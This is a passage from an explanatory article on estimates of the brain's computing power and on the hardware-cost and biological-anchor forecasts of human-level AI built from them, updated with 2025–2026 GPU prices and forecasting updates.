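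Still, the conclusion would hold even if the speech example contained a large error. By this reasoning, the brain would need more than 10^15 FLOPS only if transcription occupied less than a millionth of it, or about 86,000 neurons. Drexler argued that something similar would have to be true for a whole range of tasks. His less favorable comparisons are much less robust, since a tenfold error in the brain's share would be enough to raise the estimate to 10^15 FLOPS.

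AI Impacts lists Drexler's upper bound next to its own conversion from TEPS, whose low end is about nine times higher, and doesn't try to reconcile them. Drexler's argument at least concerns work that a computer has done, while the conversion depends on arithmetic capacity that the computers didn't use.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith's 2020 report, written for Open Philanthropy's work on when advanced AI might arrive, went much further than AI Impacts' list. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and tried to estimate how many FLOPS would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. He warned that the experts were not a representative sample, and that his way of finding them may have favored people sympathetic to low estimates.

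He used four methods:

- The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it does.
- The functional method scales up from a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, as Moravec and Drexler did.
- The limit method uses physics and the brain's energy supply to set a ceiling.
- The communication method starts from how much information the brain moves, as AI Impacts did.

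Carlsmith relied most on the mechanistic method, which assumes that a process inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it affects the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. So he estimated the computation needed for ordinary signaling between neurons, for learning, and for other kinds of signals.

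For ordinary signaling, Carlsmith began with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. He based the firing rate on AI Impacts' range of 0.1 to 2, which he found reasonable, so his estimate is not an independent check on their count of signals. He lowered the top of the range to 1 because Lennie had estimated only 0.94 for the cortex, even with assumptions that all tended to understate the energy used by a spike and so overstate the rate.

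The next step is to estimate how much computation each signal requires. In the simplest model, a signal adds a fixed number, the synapse's weight, to the receiving neuron's voltage. That takes one addition per signal, so the total is 10^13 to 10^15 FLOPS. The addition needn't be precise. One study found that a synapse's strength carries at least 4.7 bits of information, and Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be enough, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers.

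Real synapses are more complicated. They release their chemicals only some of the time, and the channels that let ions into the receiving cell open and close gradually. Carlsmith doubted the randomness would add much, since drawing from a simple probability distribution takes little computation. The gradual response could matter more. The engineer Sarpeshkar allows 40 operations for it. At 100 operations per signal, the high end becomes 10^17 FLOPS, which is also the top of the range Carlsmith found plausible for ordinary signaling and learning together. He thought the brain's other signals probably wouldn't add a comparable amount.

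This estimate counts no operations for a synapse while no spike is arriving, but many simulations do. A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond makes 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of signals, and each update may take several operations. Carlsmith regarded updating idle synapses as an engineering problem rather than a feature of the brain's work, and some newer chips aim to skip those updates. Much of the gap between his estimate and Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a spiking network comes from whether they are counted.

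The experts disagreed mainly about where the burden of proof lies. Some start with simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that a neuron does anything more, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that a model can leave something out. Neuroscientists can't yet settle this because nobody knows what task most brain circuits perform, which makes it hard to say which details matter.

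Better recordings may not be enough either. As Carlsmith recounts, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience's methods in 2017 on a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor in which they could observe and alter anything. The methods revealed structure in the data but didn't explain how the chip processes information.

The limit method sets an upper bound without requiring knowledge of which details matter. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases a minimum amount of heat. Sandberg used this principle in 2016 to argue that a brain running on 20 watts can perform no more than 1.6 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. He took the minimum to be 1.3 × 10^-21 joules; the usual value for one bit at body temperature is about 3 × 10^-21, which would lower the bound to 7 × 10^21. Either figure limits FLOPS only if the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP a computer would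 need to do the same work. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that the true requirement exceeds such a limit, but he didn't consider the method conclusive.

Carlsmith gave the communication method the least attention. He reports AI Impacts' conversion as roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOPS and says that such estimates may prove informative, but that he has not vetted them and included them mostly to encourage further work. His main range overlaps with that conversion, but the overlap is weak confirmation because both use the same firing rate and the conversion's extra factor of 530 comes from the design of supercomputers.

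Carlsmith's overall conclusions were:

- 10^15 FLOPS is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software.
- There is less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21.
- His median for one particular type of brain model, the type that best fits his mechanistic evidence, is around 10^15.

These figures are probabilities, unlike the median of AI Impacts' old list, but they are one person's judgment. They imply less than a one-in-ten chance that the requirement falls in the top seven orders of magnitude of AI Impacts' range, where two of Sandberg and Bostrom's three levels fall. They don't rule out a requirement far below 10^15, since none of the four methods directly measures the minimum.

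### Whether FLOPS makes sense for a brain

In a comment that AI Impacts published under its FLOPS estimates, a reader objected that the measure is meaningless for a brain, because brains don't handle floating-point numbers and how hard something is to simulate shows little about how much it computes. A modest processor from the early 2000s can perfectly imitate a Z80, a chip used in early home computers. Simulating three large molecules among a couple of thousand others takes a powerful machine and a great many floating-point operations, but nobody, the reader argued, would say the molecules do more meaningful computation than the chip.

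Carlsmith replies that he is asking only how many FLOPS would be enough to do the brain's tasks. In a variant of his bridge comparison, one can work out how many bricks would be enough to replace a steel bridge, but not how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to. For brains, "equivalent" could refer to the FLOPS needed to do the same tasks by any method, by a brainlike method, or with software that people could realistically find, and these numbers could be very different.

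The reply works for Carlsmith's question, and the example of the molecules is then a reason for caution about upper limits taken from detailed simulations. The objection is stronger against AI Impacts' statement that a brain "would perform" some number of FLOPS if it shared the computers' ratio, because that statement treats FLOPS as something a brain has.

The reader also complained that FLOPS describes only one part of a processor, and Carlsmith largely agrees, as his caveat about memory and fast connections shows. A hamster's brain has about a thousandth as many neurons as a human's. By a simple count of neurons, simulating a hamster's brain at a thousand times its normal speed would take about as many FLOPS as simulating a human's at normal speed, but it would need far less memory and would not think like a human. Carlsmith relates that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich didn't have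 the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store all the synaptic weights in his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

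## Forecasts built on the estimates, and how they turned out

To turn an estimate of the brain's computing power into a date, a forecaster needs three more numbers: the price of computing, how fast that price is falling, and the price at which a machine could compete with a human. Grace (2015) combined them in April 2015. A FLOPS-hour, the use of one FLOPS of capacity for an hour, then cost about $10^-13, and the price had been falling roughly tenfold every four years. For comparison she used a human who costs $100 an hour. With Kurzweil's estimate the calculation runs:

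- 10^16 FLOPS × $10^-13 = $1,000 an hour in 2015
- $1,000 is one factor of ten above $100, so the price reaches $100 four years later, in 2019

| Source of the brain estimate | FLOPS | Price per hour in 2015 | Year the price reaches $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 | $3 | 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10^18 | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | 10^22 | $1 billion | 2043 |
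| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome | 10^25 | $1 trillion | 2055 |

The first and last dates are 46 years apart entirely because the brain estimates differ. But at this rate a tenfold error moves the date by only four years, which is why Grace accepted a rough conversion from MIPS to FLOPS.

The dates also depend on how much people will pay. Moravec expected computers suitable for humanlike robots in the 2020s because he assumed that hardware as powerful as a brain would first have to fall to $1,000. He thought more expensive machines would be used for scientific problems that nothing else could solve. Grace expected someone to build an AI by the time the hardware cost $1 million, since a computer that lasts three years and replaces a $50-an-hour worker is worth about that much. The thousandfold difference in price accounts for about 12 years. Grace's reasoning is more convincing, because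 a $1,000 machine working 40 hours a week for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour, and buyers would have had good reason to pay far more to get one much earlier.

Sandberg and Bostrom had made their own forecasts for a $1 million project. They got 2019, 2033 and 2044 for their three levels of detail by extrapolating supercomputer prices, and 2042, 2068 and 2087 by extrapolating the prices of ordinary computers. Grace's dates fall between the two sets.

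### The price of a brain in TEPS

To estimate the price of TEPS, AI Impacts started with the Sequoia supercomputer, which cost about $250 million. Over a five-year life, that is $5,704 an hour, and cheap electricity adds $394. Dividing the total by 23,751 GTEPS gives $0.26 per GTEPS-hour. This estimate leaves out staff, buildings and software. The prices of the other machines were less certain, but the estimate for an iPad 3, near the bottom of the Graph 500 list, was also $0.26 per GTEPS-hour.

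At that price, AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) puts the cost of matching the brain's communication performance at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. Graph 500 was too new to show a price trend, so AI Impacts assumed that TEPS would get cheaper as fast as FLOPS had. If prices fell tenfold every four years, the low figure would reach $100 an hour in about 7 years, around 2022, and the high figure in about 13, around 2028.

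These prices are about five times the result of converting the same brain estimate to FLOPS and applying Grace's price for FLOPS. FLOPS cost more on a supercomputer because the buyer also pays for fast connections. The costs of FLOPS and TEPS shouldn't be added together, because anyone who buys a machine for its TEPS also gets its FLOPS. Storage adds little to the cost. AI Impacts put the brain's memory at 10 to 100 terabytes, which cost at most 7 cents an hour in 2015. That price is for slow storage, though, and a running model would need much of its data in fast memory.

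### The slower forecast of 2017

By 2009 Moravec had noticed that computers were getting cheaper more slowly, and moved his forecast to 20 or 30 years from then. In 2015 Grace knew of no evidence for a slowdown. By 2017 AI Impacts had found that there was one, and that the price of hardware was falling tenfold only every 10 to 16 years.

AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) uses the slower rate. It defines human-level hardware as hardware that computes as much as a human brain at no greater cost than a human, and calculates the years until it arrives as:

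T = log_R(H ÷ C)

H is the FLOPS per dollar that hardware needs to reach. To calculate it, AI Impacts took its TEPS-based estimate for the brain, 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOPS, and divided by $2.6 million, the cost of three years of continuous human work at $100 an hour. This gives an H of 0.4 to 13 × 10^10. C, the FLOPS per dollar of cheap hardware in 2017, is 0.3 to 30 × 10^9. R, the factor by which FLOPS per dollar grows each year, ranges from 1.16 (tenfold in 16 years) to 1.78 (tenfold in four).

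The extreme combinations, both at the slow rate, put human-level hardware anywhere from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. At the fast rate, the same values of H and C give about 3 years in the past to 11 in the future. AI Impacts then replaced the end points with probability distributions, which gave a range of −14 to 22 years. A much wider set of brain estimates gave −31 to 99. Weighting the narrow set at 60% and the wide one at 40%, AI Impacts settled on these probabilities:

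- 30% that human-level hardware already existed
- 45% that it would arrive by 2040
- 25% that it would arrive later

It was not confident in them. The narrow set depends on the conversion from TEPS, and the 60% weight is a judgment.

### What FLOPS cost now

Rents for NVIDIA's H100, a chip released in 2022 and widely used for AI, show how far prices have fallen. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari 2026), a guide from the computing marketplace Akash, gives on-demand rents of about $2 to $12 an hour as of November and cites a median near $3.39.

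How many FLOPS that buys depends on the precision of the numbers. By NVIDIA's specifications, an H100 peaks at about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOPS with 32-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, which are common in AI, it reaches 9.9 × 10^14. At the median rent, a FLOPS-hour costs:

- 32-bit: $3.39 ÷ (6.7 × 10^13) ≈ $5.1 × 10^-14
- 16-bit: $3.39 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ $3.4 × 10^-15

Grace's trend implied an 800-fold fall from $10^-13 between April 2015 and November 2026. The 32-bit price has only halved. The 16-bit price is about 29 times lower than Grace's figure, which works out to a tenfold fall every eight years. (Grace didn't specify a precision, but most chips in 2015 gained little speed from going below 32 bits.)

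Rents include electricity and the owner's profit, so purchase prices make a fairer comparison with 2015, when hardware cost about $3 × 10^-9 per FLOPS. According to Fluence's *NVIDIA H100 Deep Dive*, a server with eight H100s costs $400,000 or more, or at least $50,000 per chip. At $50,000 per chip, the price per FLOPS is about a quarter of the 2015 price at 32-bit precision, which is a tenfold fall every 18 years. At 16-bit precision it is about a sixtieth, which is a tenfold fall every 6 years. Newer chips may cost less per FLOPS than the H100, but these estimates assume the chip's peak speed, and real programs reach only part of it.

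| Source of the brain estimate | Forecast year for $100 an hour | Price per hour in late 2026, 32-bit | Price per hour in late 2026, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 2009 | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Kurzweil | 2019 | $510 | $34 |
| Spiking network | 2027 | $51,000 | $3,400 |
| Electrophysiology | 2043 | $510 million | $34 million |
| Metabolome | 2055 | $510 billion | $34 billion |

The 16-bit column is more relevant to Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates, which concern matching what the brain does, because neural networks run well at that precision. Carlsmith guessed that even 8 bits would be enough to represent the strength of a synapse. At 16 bits, both prices are now below $100, though Kurzweil's is still above $100 at 32 bits. The 16-bit speed comes from circuits that only multiply matrices, so a detailed simulation of cells might not be able to use it. The true price for Sandberg and Bostrom's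 levels is therefore probably closer to the 32-bit column.

The 2027 date is almost certainly too early, because even the 16-bit price would have to fall 34-fold in about a year. If that price keeps falling tenfold every eight years, the last three rows will reach $100 around 2039, 2071 and 2095, close to the dates Sandberg and Bostrom got from the prices of ordinary computers. Even that rate may be hard to sustain, because part of the gain came from lower precision, and chipmakers can't keep halving the number of bits.

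Prices can also rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, as AI companies competed for chips. The forecasts treated hardware prices as a trend leading to AI and did not allow for AI raising those prices.

By the 2017 formula, an H100 server delivers about 2 × 10^10 FLOPS per dollar at 16 bits, which is within the range AI Impacts required. At 32 bits it delivers 0.13 × 10^10, which is below that range. So even at today's prices, whether human-level hardware exists depends on the precision and on which brain estimate is right.

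### The new Graph 500 record

In November 2025 NVIDIA announced a score of 410 trillion TEPS, or 4.1 × 10^14, which put it first on the Graph 500 list. The run used 8,192 H100s in a commercial data center in Dallas. RIKEN's *Results of the World Supercomputer Rankings for “Fugaku” (November 2025)* (2025) confirms that Fugaku, the previous leader, had dropped to second.

The network had 2.2 trillion nodes and 35 trillion edges, the same size as the one Sequoia searched, so the two scores are easy to compare. The new score is 17 times Sequoia's, 23 times the low end of AI Impacts' range for the brain, and about two-thirds of the high end. Taken at face value, the record means a computer now matches the brain's communication across most of that range. But if the program examines only a tenth of the edges counted in its score, as Kogge suggests is possible, its real rate is 4.1 × 10^13 TEPS,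 which is closer to the low end.

The price has fallen much less than AI Impacts assumed. At $50,000 per chip, the machine would cost about $410 million, or $1,000 per GTEPS, compared with $11,000 for Sequoia. That is a tenfold fall in about 11 years, within the slower range that AI Impacts reported for hardware in 2017. With the purchase price spread over five years and electricity excluded, a brain's worth of TEPS would cost about $410 to $15,000 an hour. Renting it at the median rate would cost $1,200 to $43,000 an hour. The first forecast date, 2022, has passed, and both low estimates are above $100 an hour. If prices keep falling tenfold every 11 years, the purchase-based figures will reach $100 between about 2033 and 2050.

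Part of the improvement came from new NVIDIA software that lets the chips send messages to each other directly, without going through an ordinary processor. On Graph500's June 2025 list, a machine in Dallas with 512 H100 servers scored 126,815 GTEPS, or 248 per server. The November run reached about 400 per server with the same type of chip.

### From running a brain to training one

Grace calculated the cost of running a brain-sized program, assuming that someone already had the program. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that in 2020 Open Philanthropy asked one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, when human-level AI would arrive. Her answer included the cost of producing the program. Modern AI models learn by training, which Cold Takes' *forecasting transformative ai* likens to a massive amount of trial and error, and training costs more for bigger models and more complex tasks.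 Cotra therefore estimated training compute, the total number of operations needed to produce a model, instead of the operations per second needed to run it.

She considered six possible answers, or "biological anchors," which Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains. The lifetime anchor assumes that training takes as much computation as a human brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor uses all the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons. Three more start with a neural network about as powerful as the brain and use the observed relationship between a network's size and its training needs. They differ in how much data they assume is needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. The sixth starts from the genome.

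The brain's FLOPS enter the lifetime anchor directly. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so with Carlsmith's median of 10^15 FLOPS:

10^15 FLOPS × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations

At today's median rental price and the H100's peak 16-bit speed, that costs about $1 million. AI companies passed 10^24 operations years ago without producing a model that could do everything a person can, so either matching the brain takes far more than 10^15 FLOPS or training a model is much less efficient than a child's learning. The three neural-network anchors allow for the second possibility. They are also more sensitive to the brain estimate, because a model ten times larger needs more data as well as more computation for each piece of data, so it takes more than ten times the training compute.

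Cotra combined the anchors in a weighted average and compared it with the growth in available computing. She also counted better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, and the combined total is called effective compute. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives her median forecast as 2050.

### The dispute over biological anchors

In his 2021 essay "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works," the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to forecasting AI from the brain's computing power. He argued that an AI would use computation differently from a brain, so the amount a brain needs is little guide to the amount an AI would need. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also thought that a new kind of algorithm could change how much computation AI needs,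 and that past progress gives no way to estimate by how much.

The track record partly supported him. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, notes that Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would come in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. But it also notes that around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted the late 2020s. Those predictions look close to many current forecasts, even though hardware prices fell more slowly than Grace's trend implied.

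Holden Karnofsky, who wrote Cold Takes and helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that the method is about "bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines." This answers part of the objection, because an upper limit requires only an estimate of how much training would be enough, and a better algorithm would make AI arrive sooner than that limit. But it doesn't justify 2050 as a best guess, and the upper limit still requires an argument that training a brain-sized network by known methods would work.

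Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that much of Cotra's approach has held up. Progress since 2020 has come from building giant data centers, and effective compute has been a workable measure of improvements in algorithms. This is good evidence for forecasting AI from computing power, but weaker evidence for using the brain to set the target, because AI would also have improved with more computing power if the right target had nothing to do with the brain.

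High brain estimates can also support late dates for advanced AI. In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at 0.4%, the product of ten conditional probabilities. One of these was a 16% chance that running an AI as capable as a human would cost less than $25 an hour, which relied on an estimate of 10^20 to 10^21 FLOPS for the brain. At today's 16-bit price, that much computing costs $340,000 to $3.4 million an hour. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOPS brings this down to $3.40 an hour, already below their threshold. Raising the 16% to 100% would still leave the total at 2.5%, so most of their pessimism comes from the other nine probabilities.

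### Forecasts in 2026

Some models still base their estimate of the training compute needed for human-level AI on the brain. The AI Futures Project says that Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, do this in the same way as Cotra, but also account for AI speeding up its own development.

The AI Futures Project's own model still uses effective compute, but it doesn't use estimates of the brain's computing power. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To estimate how much effective compute this takes, the project uses the evaluator METR's measurements of the longest coding tasks AI can complete, where a task's length is the time it takes people. These are measurements of what AI systems can do, but forecasters still have to decide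 what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, and that choice is uncertain too.

The AI Futures Project now revises its dates in response to evidence about AI systems. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In its second-quarter update, the group shortened its timelines only slightly, but was somewhat more confident in them because its model and evidence had improved.
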